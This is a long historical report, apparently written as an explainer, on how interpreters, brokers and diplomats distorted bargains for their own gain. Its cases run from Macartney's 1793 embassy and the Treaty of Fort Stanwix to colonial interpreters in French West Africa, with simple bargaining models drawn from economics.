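# Brokers, interpreters and diplomats who gained power over the people they served

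## How an intermediary can gain power over a principal

An intermediary is someone through whom two parties deal, such as an interpreter, broker, envoy or estate agent. People use intermediaries when they cannot talk to, reach or trust each other, and a bargain made this way is usually better than none. But both sides then depend on the intermediary for information about each other, which they can do little to check.

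Lord Macartney led a British embassy to China in 1793 to ask the Qianlong emperor for better terms of trade. On 3 October he put six requests in writing to Heshen, the emperor's chief minister. The emperor refused all six, along with a seventh, that foreigners be free to preach Christianity in China. Macartney protested that he had never asked for this, which was true. *Now your ambassador requests to allow the foreigners to preach freely?* (Lawrence Wang-chi Wong, 2020) traces the extra request to Li Zibiao, a Chinese Catholic priest trained in Naples and the only interpreter who travelled with the embassy to Beijing. Li wrote to his superiors that he had added a spoken plea that Chinese Catholics be allowed to practise their religion without persecution. Macartney knew no Chinese and the court could read his letter only in translation, so neither side could compare what he had asked for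 with what the court had been told.

Macartney and the emperor were both principals. A principal is a person, firm or government for whom someone else bargains or speaks. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025), a paper on AI systems that act for their users, distinguishes two kinds of intermediary. A representative acts for one side only, as a lawyer should. A go-between carries messages or terms for both sides, as a matchmaker does. The paper treats the difference as a matter of degree. Li's case fits this, since he came to serve the embassy and ended up carrying messages for both sides.

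In this report, the information gap is what the intermediary knows and a principal cannot check without too much effort or expense. A stake is anything the intermediary stands to gain or lose depending on how the bargain turns out, whether money, land, office or safety. The margin is the part of the gains from the bargain that the intermediary keeps beyond agreed pay. A distortion is a difference between the bargain struck and the one the principals would have struck if they had known what the intermediary knew.

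### The principal-agent problem

In what economists call the principal-agent problem, one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but knows more, wants something different, and is costly to monitor. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. The miner makes a find worth $2,000 two times in three if he works hard, but only one time in three if he idles; otherwise the find is worth $500. On a fixed wage he idles, because working hard takes effort and earns him nothing extra, and the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus, paid only for the large find, makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

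The principals of a go-between cannot see for themselves what the other side would accept. A buyer who hears "the seller wants 90" cannot tell from that alone whether the seller demanded 90 or would have taken 60.

### One bargain, worked through

A seller would accept 60 for a horse and a buyer would pay 100, which leaves 40 for them to share. They have no common language, so they use a go-between. He tells the seller that the buyer offers 70, tells the buyer that the seller wants 90, and keeps the difference of 20. If the two had known what he knew, they might have agreed on 80, so his lies cost each of them 10. Both still prefer this bargain to no sale, and neither can tell from its terms that he kept 20.

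The Russian collector Dmitry Rybolovlev bought a Modigliani from the Swiss dealer Yves Bouvier for $118 million. According to the Center for Art Law, he then learned from another collector's adviser that the previous owner had sold it for $93.5 million. Rybolovlev alleged fraud. Bouvier has always maintained his innocence and, as Art Critique's *The Bouvier Affair* (2019) reports, says that he acted as an independent seller. This defence matters because a dealer who buys and resells on his own account makes an ordinary profit, whereas a representative who keeps the same sum takes it from the person he represents. Courts dismissed many of the cases against Bouvier, and the two men settled the rest in December 2023, according to the article *Bouvier Affair* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Rybolovlev also lost a suit accusing the auction house Sotheby's of helping to dupe him, as Fortune (2024) reported.

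The horse dealer's go-between knew both limits exactly. An intermediary who has to guess does a different kind of harm, by blocking some sales that would benefit both sides. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) worked out the most profitable policy for a broker when buyer and seller can trade only through him and he knows only the range in which their values lie. Suppose each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The broker asks each side for its value, under rules that make an honest answer the best one, and allows the sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50. He then pays the seller the buyer's value minus 50 and charges the buyer the seller's value plus 50. The buyer and seller of the horse are only 40 apart, so he would block their sale. He gives it up because requiring a gap of 50 earns him more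 from other pairs.

Direct bargaining also loses some worthwhile sales, because each side hides its limit. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, when the two ranges overlap, no set of rules can bring about every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy. The best rules still complete every sale in which the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. Under one such set of rules, the buyer and seller each name a price and split the difference. When each shades their price by the amount that serves them best, the seller of the horse names 65, the buyer names 75, and they trade at 70.

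In the formulas, the best direct bargaining achieves about 84 per cent of the conceivable gains, averaged over all possible pairs. With the broker, half of the conceivable gains are lost, he keeps a quarter, and the buyer and seller share the remaining quarter. *Gains-from-Trade in Bilateral Trade with a Broker* (Hajiaghayi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2024) proves that at least half of the gains survive whenever values are spread evenly over their ranges. For other patterns of values, the surviving share can come arbitrarily close to zero, so the broker's margin can be a poor measure of the damage.

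A rival who also speaks both languages might offer the seller 72 and quote the buyer 88. The first go-between then answers with 74 and 86, and the two keep narrowing the gap until it only covers their costs. If carrying the messages costs 4, the seller ends up with about 78 and the buyer pays about 82. *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026), a theoretical paper on dealers who quote both a buying and a selling price, also finds that competitive entry drives the gap between the two prices down to the dealer's costs. This holds only if the rivals compete. Two interpreters who are cousins, for example, may find it easier to keep the gap at 20 and split it.

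Suppose instead that there is one go-between, on an agreed fee of 5 a bargain, and that one time in ten the buyer can find out what the seller really received. The buyer dismisses any go-between he catches lying. A lie brings the go-between 20 at once, which he keeps even if caught, but carries a one-in-ten chance of losing all later work. Lying therefore pays whenever that later work is worth less than 200. Counting back from the end of his career, he does best to stay honest until sixteen bargains remain, then lie in every one until he is caught. If the buyer could check half the prices, lying would pay only in the last three bargains. The checks give him no reason to take 15 or 10 instead of 20, because a small lie risks the same dismissal as a large one. They also do very little if the buyer has nobody else to hire, since he cannot then credibly threaten dismissal.

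Finally, if the parties learn each other's language, they can meet and settle somewhere near 80, and the go-between can charge only for whatever time he still saves them. Dealing directly, or through one's own trained staff, is a bypass, and it costs money. A buyer who pays 80 instead of 90 saves 10 a bargain, so lessons that cost 300 take thirty bargains to pay off. A buyer who comes once a year will probably keep using the go-between. An intermediary who sees this has a reason to keep his margin just low enough that nobody bothers to learn the language.

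### Four sources of power

Control of language is the most obvious source of an intermediary's power. A go-between who controls nothing else loses that power if his principal learns the language. Fluency also invites suspicion, because people who can interpret have usually lived among the other side. As the historian Henrietta Harrison remarks in a passage quoted by the Asian Review of Books, "their loyalties could never be entirely clear."

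An intermediary can gain power by controlling access even between people who speak the same language, if they cannot find or approach each other. Fortune (2024), reporting on the opening of the Sotheby's trial, described an art market in which middlemen stand between very rich buyers and sellers who do not always know each other's identity. Sociologists use the term "structural hole" for a missing link between two sides that a third party connects.

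An intermediary who can guarantee a deal has a source of power that lasts even after his principal has learned the other side's language and met them. Suppose a buyer values some goods at 100 and the seller will accept no less than 60, but the buyer fears that one seller in four will take his money and deliver nothing. He will then pay a stranger at most 75, which leaves 15 to bargain over instead of 40. An intermediary who knows this seller is reliable can pledge his own money on delivery at little risk. The buyer will then pay up to 100, and the intermediary can charge for the guarantee.

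The last source of power is memory, which builds up slowly. Between 1725 and 1727 Massachusetts made peace with the Abenaki of Maine in Dummer's Treaty, which existed only in English. Ghere (1984) notes in *Mistranslations and Misinformation* that at every later conference up to 1752 the colony relied on John Gyles or Joseph Bean, who had both interpreted the original talks. Any discrepancy between the written treaty and what the Abenaki had heard could pass from one conference to the next, because the interpreters who might have exposed it had introduced it themselves.

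### Gain, error and habit

An intermediary can distort a message without gaining from it. Macartney read the emperor's refusal in a Latin version by two French missionaries at the court, Nicolas Raux and Louis de Poirot, who translated sentence by sentence while an official read a draft aloud. The Chinese text referred to Catholicism, which the court took to be the religion of all Westerners. In the Latin version, Macartney wished to spread the *English* religion, meaning Protestantism. Wong judges this an honest misreading by two Catholic priests who were thinking of England's break from Rome. But the priests deliberately added expressions of respect for the British king to the same document, as Poirot later told Macartney. They had also wanted to drop the passage on preaching, but feared that the court would have a third person check their work.

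So one page held both a mistake and a deliberate change, and Macartney could not tell them apart. The difference affects the remedy. A go-between who lives off the margin bends every bargain in his own favour, and taking away his stake should stop him, but it will not stop mistakes. In an interview with the China-Britain Business Council, Harrison pointed out that an interpreter who must remember a speech and then repeat it loses some of it. Habits are even harder to classify, because an interpreter who always softens rude language may push bargains in a steady direction without gaining from it. Whether mediators without a stake distort bargains is therefore a separate question from whether corrupt ones do.

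The embassy had budgeted £300 for two interpreters, but Wong found only one payment to Li in its accounts, £6 for buttons. Li had joined for religious reasons, after the British promised to help China's Catholics, a promise they did not keep. He therefore had an interest in the outcome of the negotiations but made no financial profit from them. Later his own safety was at stake too. When Macartney denied the preaching request to Songyun, the official escorting him south, Li had to interpret a denial that would have exposed him. Songyun then reported to the emperor that Macartney admitted having asked for toleration, on behalf of Westerners living in China. Wong concludes that Li invented the admission to protect himself. Harrison, in *A faithful interpreter?*, judges his work as a whole more kindly, describing him as a mediator who helped each side accept the other's position. Both accounts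 can be right, since Li could have helped the negotiations along while also using them for his own ends.

### How historians find out, and what they miss

For about two hundred years nobody could explain the emperor's seventh refusal. Historians supposed that he had guessed at British intentions, or that Portuguese missionaries had provoked him. In 1996 the Italian scholar Michele Fatica explained it by publishing evidence from Li's side, which had been held in Italian archives. Rival records like these are the best evidence of a distortion. In the case of the horse, the seller's accounts would show 70 and the buyer's 90, and only someone who compared the two would notice the discrepancy.

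Most of the remaining evidence comes from complaints and trials. A Jesuit, Étienne Lauverjat, gave the Abenaki a second translation of Dummer's Treaty, which differed sharply from what the colony's interpreters had told them. Their spokesman Loron protested by letter that he had never submitted to King George, and asked for future letters in French, which many of his people understood. But an accusation proves little by itself. Bean accused the priest of misleading the Abenaki, and Chen (2024), in a review of Harrison's *The Perils of Interpreting*, observes that interpreters risked becoming scapegoats for difficulties inherent in such encounters. Ghere gives most weight to the Abenaki's conduct, noting that for thirty years they acted as if the treaty said what Loron claimed it did and ignored the clauses he disowned.

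The surviving cases lean towards intermediaries who were careless, unlucky or had literate enemies, because a distortion that nobody suspected produced no protest, second translation or lawsuit. Honest interpreting also left few traces, so nobody can work out from these records how often intermediaries cheated. Sometimes the records omit intermediaries altogether. Benjamin West's painting of William Penn's 1682 treaty with the Lenape shows the English and the Lenape but, according to a University of Colorado Boulder article, no interpreters.

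## Interpreters and land agents on the North American colonial frontier

No treaty council could work without interpreters, though West left them out of his picture. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the most important councils in the northern colonies were with the Iroquois, or Six Nations, a confederacy of Mohawks, Oneidas, Onondagas, Cayugas, Senecas and Tuscaroras in what is now upstate New York. The Six Nations also claimed to speak for peoples further south and west, including the Shawnees and the Lenape, whom colonists called the Delawares. New York and Pennsylvania wanted furs, allies against the French and, increasingly, land.

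### How a treaty council worked

In *A Friend To Go Between Them*, Hagedorn (1988) reconstructs council procedure from meetings held between 1740 and 1770. Messengers first carried invitations, each with a string or belt of wampum (shell beads), because the Iroquois ignored any message that came without one. The hosts greeted their guests at the edge of the woods. Each side then mourned the other's recent dead, in a ritual that wiped away tears and cleared throats so that everyone could speak candidly. The English found this tedious, but no business could begin until both sides had finished it.

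A speaker made his proposals one section at a time and handed over wampum with each. The interpreter translated each section in full once the speaker had finished it. The listeners withdrew to confer before answering, since the Iroquois thought a quick reply showed a shallow mind. When they came back, they laid out the belts in the order they had received them, repeated what the speaker had said with each, and replied with belts of their own. Meanwhile, a colonial clerk took minutes. If the council had agreed to a sale of land, the chiefs put their marks on a deed and the colony handed out goods and money.

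An interpreter could alter the bargain at almost every step. He translated whole paragraphs from memory, which let him change their tone. Sir William Johnson, the Crown's superintendent of Indian affairs for the northern colonies, admitted that he sometimes "softened" speeches that were more animated than he wished, but insisted that he kept their meaning. At Easton, Pennsylvania, in 1758, the interpreters Conrad Weiser and Andrew Montour declined to translate a Mohawk speaker's furious attack on the Delaware leader Teedyuscung. The Indians would have had to act on the speech once it was in the minutes, so the two men persuaded them to let the governor hear it privately the next morning. Hagedorn thinks this averted a disaster, but counts it among the less ethical things interpreters did.

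Interpreters had as much influence before anyone spoke in public. They drafted the governors' speeches, chose the belts to go with them and advised on presents. In May 1757 one speech went through three drafts because Weiser and another interpreter, the trader George Croghan, disagreed about its tone. When Weiser went to Onondaga, the Iroquois capital, on Virginia's behalf in 1743, he did not know all the ceremonies, so he and the Onondagas settled in private what Virginia would propose. Canasatego, an Onondaga leader, then delivered the proposal.

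The two sides also kept different records, and neither could read the other's. A wampum belt helped its keeper remember a speech, but a colonist needed someone to recite what it stood for, just as an Iroquois chief depended on whoever read the English minutes to him. Hagedorn's later article, *Brokers of Understanding* (1995), describes a conference at Albany in 1682, when the Iroquois offered belts to wipe away the blood of colonists killed in their raids. The agents for Maryland and Virginia asked whether the Iroquois really expected belts to do that, and left the belts lying on the ground overnight. Until the late 1690s, the English usually calculated what the belts were worth in money to decide how much to give in return.

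### Who the interpreters were

Hagedorn counts more than a hundred men and women who interpreted in the colonies north of Virginia between 1740 and 1770, about a third of them among the Iroquois. Only a handful could interpret a council speech, which took far more skill than interpreting talk about furs. Some had one European and one Indian parent. Others learned as captives, such as Lawrence Claessen van der Volgen. French-allied Indians took him from Schenectady when he was thirteen, adopted him and raised him for about ten years. He then interpreted for New York for four decades, almost alone, and officials had to ask him how a council should be conducted.

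The regular interpreters drew salaries, but New York paid so slowly in the first years of the century that van der Volgen and two others had to petition for back pay. One of the two, Jan Baptist van Eps, gave up interpreting in about 1712 and went into trade. Ten years later the authorities prosecuted him for spreading false reports among the Indians. According to Hagedorn, nearly all interpreters traded in furs at some point, and many therefore did business with the people whose words they translated. Portland State University's *Interpreter* gives their fur trading as one reason leaders on both sides distrusted them, because the trade was notorious for fraud.

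Because interpreters were scarce, they could get more than a salary for their work. Canadian Iroquois captured Rebecca Kellogg Ashley when she was a child, and she spent twenty-five years among them. In the 1750s the missionary Gideon Hawley wanted her as an interpreter for his mission at Oquaga, but to get her he also had to hire her husband, whom he considered a fanatic and unfit for the work. The mission broke up after she died in 1757.

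Conrad Weiser (1696–1760) came to New York from Germany as a boy. When he was sixteen, his father sent him to live with a Mohawk family for several months to learn the language, and he kept up his visits for another fifteen years. He became Pennsylvania's official interpreter and its chief adviser on the Iroquois, who adopted him. The Iroquois described him as divided into two equal parts, one for themselves and one for the colonists.

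Weiser had an adviser in Shickellamy, an Oneida leader who lived at Shamokin on the Susquehanna River. Weiser's biographer Paul Wallace, whom Hagedorn cites, thought Weiser blundered dangerously when he first had to manage without Shickellamy, who died in 1748. The two men had helped arrange treaties between Pennsylvania and the Six Nations in 1732, 1736 and 1742. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Native and Colonial Go-Betweens* explains that these treaties promoted trade and asserted control over the peoples who lived between the two capitals. The Delawares were among those peoples, so an agreement that suited both parties at the council could come at the Delawares' expense.

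Andrew Montour, who died in 1772, was the son of an Oneida war chief and Madame Montour, a celebrated interpreter of French and Indian descent. A Moravian nobleman who met him in 1742 thought his features looked European, but Montour had ringed his face with paint and bear's fat. He wore a broadcloth coat and, when the nobleman addressed him in French, replied in English. Clerks listed him as a white man at some councils and as an Indian at others.

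### The Treaty of Fort Stanwix, 1768

After the Seven Years' War the British government tried to keep settlers east of the Appalachians, and failed. In 1768 it told its two superintendents to agree on a permanent boundary with the Indians. Johnson was to deal with the Six Nations, and John Stuart with the Cherokees and other southern peoples. Their lines were to meet where the Kanawha River enters the Ohio, in what is now West Virginia. Stuart signed a treaty with the Cherokees on 14 October that ended his line at that point.

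Johnson's council opened ten days later at Fort Stanwix, a disused fort in Oneida country. According to the minutes, reproduced in the Treaties Portal's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, he had arrived in September with twenty boatloads of goods, and 2,200 Indians had gathered by 22 October. Andrew Montour was one of three interpreters. Johnson spoke some Mohawk but always used an interpreter in council.

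On 28 October the Six Nations' speaker objected that the proposed line stopped too soon. He said their warriors had conquered the country as far as the Cherokee River, now the Tennessee, which joins the Ohio several hundred miles below the Kanawha. Johnson replied that the king did not deny the claim but wanted to avoid a dispute with the southern Indians. Three days later the chiefs made their final offer, a line starting at the mouth of the Cherokee River, and Johnson accepted it. The extra territory included most of present-day Kentucky.

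Land nearer home was much harder to get. The Oneidas wanted to keep the carrying place beside the fort, where traders hauled boats and goods overland between two rivers. Johnson met their chiefs at night and offered $500 for their nation and a handsome present for each chief. The next morning they told him that their people refused, because game was growing scarce and they hoped to support their families by carrying the traders' goods. Johnson called the place a trifle to them. They finally let him have it for $600 and an equal right to use it, plus what the minutes record as "the several Fees which were given in private". Paying the chiefs separately from their people gave them a stake in agreeing, though the minutes also show that they reported their people's refusal to him.

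A clergyman sent from New England by the missionary Eleazar Wheelock opposed him, telling the Oneidas that it was folly to sell. The clergyman also had an interest in the land, having asked Johnson to reserve it for religious purposes.

On 5 November Johnson's men set out the goods around the fort's buildings, where everyone could see them, and piled the cash on a table. Six chiefs then signed, one for each of the Six Nations. The Crown paid £10,460 7s 3d in goods and money, and Pennsylvania promised a further $10,000 for the land within its borders. The sellers had told the king in a speech four days earlier that "what we shall now get for it must be far short of its value".

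Two private claims went through with the public one. Traders who had lost goods in the Indian war of 1763 had sent Samuel Wharton and William Trent to ask for compensation in land, and the Six Nations signed a separate deed in the traders' favour the same day. George Croghan, the Irish trader who had argued with Weiser over drafts, sat at the council as Johnson's deputy. He held an old Indian deed to land that might now fall inside Pennsylvania. If it did, the Six Nations asked the king to give "our friend Mr Croghan" an equal amount of land elsewhere.

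Johnson spent part of the last days preparing the deed. The Six Nations had made it a condition that their warriors could keep hunting throughout the land they were giving up, because they had no other way to live. The deed expressly confirms their existing grants of land but does not mention hunting, which is covered only by the phrase "the several other humble requests contained in our said Speech".

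The Cherokees were not there to dispute the Six Nations' claim. Chiefs of the Delawares and the Ohio peoples attended, but none of them signed the deed, which gives away the land in their names as well. Officials in London seem not to have noticed. The Board of Trade, which advised the king on the colonies, described the deed as executed by the Shawnee and Delaware chiefs, among others.

The Board's report of April 1769, which Encyclopedia Virginia prints as *Representation of the Board of Trade to the King*, also accuses Johnson of letting private interests "mix themselves in this Negotiation". Nobody had told the Board where the traders' and Croghan's lands lay, or how large they were. An earlier treaty had left compensation for the traders to the king's discretion, but Johnson had allowed it to become a condition of the whole cession. London had chosen the Kanawha partly because it doubted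 that the Cherokees accepted the Six Nations' claims beyond it. Johnson let the Six Nations know of this doubt, and the Board believed this was why they insisted on the longer line.

Johnson had already defended himself to the colonial secretary in a letter of 18 November 1768, *Sir William Johnson to the Earl of Hillsborough*. He wrote that he could not refuse the Six Nations' claim without offending them and losing the rest of the boundary. He added that he had never found that the Cherokees claimed the land, and that it was better to satisfy the more formidable people. He also mentioned that most of the business had taken place in private meetings that he could not put in writing.

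The council minutes are hard to rely on. They show the Six Nations pressing land on a hesitant superintendent, Sir William Johnson, but the secretary who kept them was Guy Johnson, his deputy and son-in-law. Sir William had also held several meetings with the early arrivals before the council opened. These papers do not establish who first suggested the Cherokee River as the boundary.

*Sir William Johnson and the Treaty of Fort Stanwix, 1768* (1967) sets out historians' case against Johnson, that he was a great landlord and speculator himself and broke his instructions because other speculators needed the forbidden land. The historian Ray Billington wrote that Johnson "mercilessly fleeced the Indians who trusted him as their protector". The charge is plausible for the private grants. It explains the extension of the boundary less well, at least for the traders, because their tract lay upstream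 of the Kanawha, inside the boundary London had already wanted. Virginia, which had a commissioner at the council, gained more from the extension and soon asked for the Cherokee line to be moved west.

The Six Nations were also less helpless than the word "fleeced" suggests. The publisher's description of Campbell's *Speculators in empire* (2012) calls them "far from naive" and points out that they were selling land they claimed but did not live on. World History Commons' *Excerpts from the Treaty of Fort Stanwix (1768)* adds that the sale drew English attention away from their homeland in New York. On this view, the people who hunted in the Ohio country lost the most, and the Six Nations had bypassed them in selling it, much as Johnson had bypassed London in buying it.

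The result clearly distorted the Crown's wishes, which it had put in writing beforehand, and the Crown objected in writing afterwards. It also cost money. Stuart reported that the Cherokees would not give up land just because the northern Indians had sold it. Moving their boundary to cover Virginia's settlements would take a separate purchase, which he put at £2,000. According to the National Park Service's *1768 Boundary Line Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, the Board ordered Johnson to renegotiate and he refused. Stuart's line with the Cherokees was moved in 1770 instead.

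The Park Service's account says that there was less conflict in the west afterwards, but this is hard to reconcile with the events of 1774, when Virginia went to war with the Shawnees as settlers and surveyors poured into Kentucky. After a battle at the mouth of the Kanawha, the Shawnees had to give up their hunting grounds south of the Ohio. According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Fort Stanwix*, Indigenous leaders of the region used the Fort Stanwix treaty to hold the British to the Ohio as a permanent boundary until the end of the War of 1812.

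### Teedyuscung's clerk

Colonial governors had ways of checking their interpreters. Robert Hunter, governor of New York from 1710, trusted the official interpreters at Albany so little that he kept Madame Montour beside him to say whether they had translated truly. *Indian, Métis, and Euro-American Women on Multiple Frontiers* reports that he said he would never hear the truth without her. When Weiser and a colleague disagreed over part of a Seneca chief's speech in 1756, they settled the meaning with the Indians before delivering it. A year later Governor William Denny of Pennsylvania asked Indian speakers to go over their speeches with the interpreters in advance.

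The Indians found it harder to check the written record, because only the colonists kept one. Teedyuscung had particular reason to worry about documents. In 1737 William Penn's sons produced a paper that the Delawares could not read. The sons said it was an old deed granting them as much Delaware land as a man could walk in a day and a half. They had a path cleared and hired fast walkers, who covered far more ground than the Delawares had expected. When the Delawares refused to leave, Pennsylvania turned to the Six Nations, who claimed to speak for them. At the council of 1742 Canasatego ordered the Delawares off, and they lost the land.

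During the Seven Years' War some Delawares raided Pennsylvania's settlements, and the colony needed peace. Teedyuscung came to Easton in 1756 and told Governor Denny that the Delawares' grievances included fraud over land. Hagedorn notes that he already brought private interpreters to some conferences. When talks resumed at Easton in July 1757, he also demanded his own clerk to take minutes alongside the governor's. Denny and Croghan resisted, but gave way when Teedyuscung refused to continue without one. The job went to Charles Thomson, a young schoolmaster from Philadelphia.

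At that conference, officials read over a speech that Teedyuscung had made on 28 July and found it "very obscure". They had Croghan call him, his council and the interpreters to a private meeting to explain it. A second set of minutes was useful here because a single clerk could have recorded the explanation in place of the speech.

Thomson was not neutral either. He taught at a Quaker school, and leading Quakers, who opposed the Penn family politically, had encouraged Teedyuscung to press the complaint. They wanted to show that the Penns' land dealings had caused the war. This kind of check works as long as the checker shares the interests of the party relying on him, and the Quakers shared Teedyuscung's only in part. A clerk also could do nothing about a deed that was already twenty years old. The government eventually appointed Johnson to hear the dispute, and Teedyuscung withdrew the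 fraud charge in front of him in 1762.

### Whose side were they on?

Historians disagree about how far such people belonged to either side. Many who wrote in the 1980s and 1990s saw them as cultural brokers who lived between two worlds and held the peace together. Margaret Connell Szasz edited a book of their biographies on this theme, *Between Indian and White Worlds*. Richard White called the shared customs that grew up between Europeans and Indians a "middle ground". Daniel Richter stressed that for Indians in eastern North America peace was a state of mind, "good thoughts" between nations. Maintaining it therefore took constant visits, gifts and condolences, and somebody who knew how to arrange them. Hagedorn draws on all three and credits interpreters with teaching the English this diplomacy.

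If they are right, both peoples had an interest in what the interpreters did, even when an interpreter left things out, as Weiser did by staying silent at Easton in 1758. Weiser's living also depended on the two sides continuing to talk, but White's middle ground did not require anyone to be selfless. In a passage Hagedorn quotes, White says that each side learned enough of the other's reasoning "to put it to their own purposes".

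James Merrell takes a darker view in *Into the American Woods* (2000), a history of Pennsylvania's negotiators. He argues that most of them stayed loyal to their own side, however well they knew the other. They did help to keep what Largent, in a review of the book, calls a "Long Peace", which lasted until about 1750. On Merrell's reading, though, colonial interpreters worked for peace because it let the colonists keep acquiring land without fighting for it. Their skill helped the Indians only as long as the Indians and the colony had the same goals.

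Land is the best test between these views because one side's gain was usually the other's loss, and on land the evidence favours Merrell. The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia lists bribes, liquor, fake maps and vague treaty wording among the methods that colonial intermediaries used. Johnson fits less neatly because he defied his own government, but in doing so he favoured colonists and their land companies. Andrew Montour is the most likely candidate for a man between two worlds, but he spent nearly thirty years interpreting for Pennsylvania, Johnson and the British at Fort Pitt. Hagedorn warns against dismissing such people as unscrupulous, since somebody at a council could often catch a false translation. However, accurate translation would not have prevented the Shawnees from losing Kentucky at Fort Stanwix.

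## Interpreters in French West Africa

France had conquered the people of French West Africa, so they had much less room to refuse than the Six Nations, who could decline to sell land, as the Oneidas at first did. From 1895 France grouped its colonies there into a federation, which eventually stretched from Mauritania to Niger. French officers called commandants ran the districts. A commandant collected taxes, investigated crimes and had a say in who became chief. People came to him for a hearing, a judgment, a post or an exemption, and most could speak to him only through his interpreter.

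Commandants were few and seldom stayed long. In 1913 the district of Koutiala, in what is now Mali, had seven Europeans among nearly 220,000 people (Teska 2022, *Dead-End Scandal in M'Pésoba*). An officer who expected a transfer had little reason to learn a language that people in his next district might not speak. Garane (2015, *The Invisibility of the African Interpreter*) quotes a common saying that the commandant passes but the interpreter stays. A former administrator told Mopoho (2001, *Statut de l'interprète dans l'administration coloniale en Afrique francophone*) that commandants moved so often that the interpreter became the district's memory. The interpreter told each newcomer what had caused a quarrel and how earlier commandants had ruled on similar ones.

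### From the commandant's door to the village

A villager with a complaint first had to get in to see the French commandant. The writer Amadou Hampâté Bâ (1901–1991), who worked as a colonial clerk in his youth, describes in his memoirs how his mother did so. The French had deposed his stepfather, a chief, and were about to exile him to a town 700 kilometres away. She wanted to go with him, so she asked the interpreter, Babilen Touré, to speak to the commandant for her. Such a request required a present, called the "nocturnal thing" because people handed it over after dark.

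Once a villager was admitted to see the commandant, the interpreter chose how to word the complaint. *Interpreting Colonial Power in French Guinea* (Osborn 2006) quotes a 1922 article by Camille Guy, a former governor of the colony. Guy recalled an investigation in which his interpreter falsified what the witnesses said. He found out only because his house servant told him, and he believed he would otherwise have committed a "monstrous" injustice.

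Interpreters could influence the choice of a chief because a new commandant hardly knew the candidates. Baba Alimou, who became ruler of the Futa-Jallon in Guinea in 1898, later listed the gifts he had given an interpreter to help his bid.

Finally, the interpreter told people what the commandant had decided. The novelist Ahmadou Kourouma, who grew up under French rule, remembered that nobody else could say what the white man had said. In 1899 one interpreter brought a village chief a letter, supposedly from the French resident, ordering the village to give the interpreter some goats. Bâ describes a subtler method. Many parents feared that the French school would turn their sons against their faith, so they paid the interpreter and the schoolmaster to give the commandant a false reason why the boys could not attend.

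Mopoho notes that interpreters could legally charge private clients for their services. A villager would probably have found it hard to tell a fee from a bribe.

### The circle of iron

In *'Circle of Iron'*, Osborn (2003) argues that low-ranking African employees often controlled what French officials and local people learned about each other. The article uses case studies from French Guinea and French Soudan (now Mali) in the 1890s and early 1900s, when conquest was giving way to occupation. The circle in the title comes from a case in Guinea. According to Cristofaro's summary in *The Rise of the 'Impenetrable Hedge'*, an interpreter and a chief built a "wall of deceit and lies" around a French commander.

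A commander who doubted his interpreter would naturally turn to the chief, but if he also doubted the chief, he had to question the villagers through the interpreter. If the chief and the interpreter had agreed on a false story, either check was unlikely to expose it.

Teska notes that Africans outside such circles also got their way with officials. In 1913 Naba Kamara, who lived with a French cotton trader in the village of M'Pésoba, accused the village chief of having her poisoned. The trader was a close friend of the commandant. A court sentenced the chief to a year in prison and banished him on the basis of contradictory testimony. Five years later he petitioned a new commandant, who questioned the trader's servant boy again. The boy now said that Kamara and her lover had made him accuse the chief. The commandant restored the chief to office, though Teska considers the new evidence hardly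 better than the old. Teska describes Kamara as a powerful political figure in her own right, but the trader's friendship with the commandant also helped get her accusation investigated. The case also shows that a commandant's transfer could help people he had refused to hear.

### Boubou Penda and Ernest Noirot

Ernest Noirot joined the colonial service in 1886 and, while posted in Senegal, hired Boubou Penda as a house servant. Boubou was helping with official business by 1889, when his shaky signature appears on a treaty that Noirot made with local chiefs. Noirot always said that Boubou came from a noble family, but almost everyone else believed he came from a family of slaves. Osborn thinks this likely, because the French could find few other men willing to work for them.

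In 1897 Noirot became the first French resident in the Futa-Jallon, a Muslim state that had just come under French protection. Two rival families took turns holding its highest office, that of almamy, for two years each. When an almamy from one family refused to step down in 1896, Oumarou Bademba, from the other family, asked for help from the French, who made him almamy in return for permission to build a post. Noirot had the job of overseeing the new almamy and brought Boubou as his interpreter.

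Noirot called Boubou "my son" and told everyone that Boubou spoke for him. A French colleague, Georges Hubert, later testified that people warned him as soon as he arrived that anyone who wanted to get on with Noirot had to get on with Boubou.

In December 1898 some African soldiers attacked Boubou because he had reported them for stealing alcohol, and Noirot joined the fight to defend him. A blacksmith told the French officials investigating the brawl that Boubou had taken some rings from the blacksmith's brother in the market and beaten him, then hit the blacksmith too when he complained. The officials did nothing about the accusation.

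The next year, the village chief showed the letter about the goats to a French official named Rauch. Boubou insisted the letter was genuine and told Rauch to enforce it. Rauch wrote to warn Noirot that his interpreter was using his name to steal. Rauch was offering Noirot a second opinion, as Madame Montour had offered Governor Hunter, but Noirot was furious. According to another Frenchman, Noirot told Rauch to show Boubou respect and hated Rauch from then on. After that, Noirot's other colleagues had little reason to tell him anything about Boubou.

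The most serious accusation concerns the almamy. In 1898 Noirot invoked the two-year rule and replaced Bademba with Baba Alimou, a weak candidate from the other family who was probably ineligible. Bademba gave investigators a different explanation in 1905. He said he had given Boubou money and a wife, but Boubou also wanted to marry Satourou, a rich noblewoman engaged to Bademba's son. Bademba kept refusing, and Boubou threatened to have him deposed. Satourou married the son, who paid Boubou 300 francs to leave her alone. Boubou took the money, then abducted her, held her at the French post for four days and raped her there.

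Boubou earned 30 francs a month in those years, so the son's payment alone came to ten months' salary. He also took cattle, grain, cloth, gold and slaves from villagers and nobles. Another interpreter, Alioune Salifou, had once watched him count two sacks of gold dust and gold pieces, and said that Boubou owned many slaves who farmed and tended his herds.

Both men prospered for several years. In 1900 Noirot became director of native affairs in Conakry, the most important post in the colony after the governor's. Boubou went with him, was promoted one grade in 1902 and was soon among the colony's better-paid African employees. In 1903 they received neighbouring plots of land outside the town.

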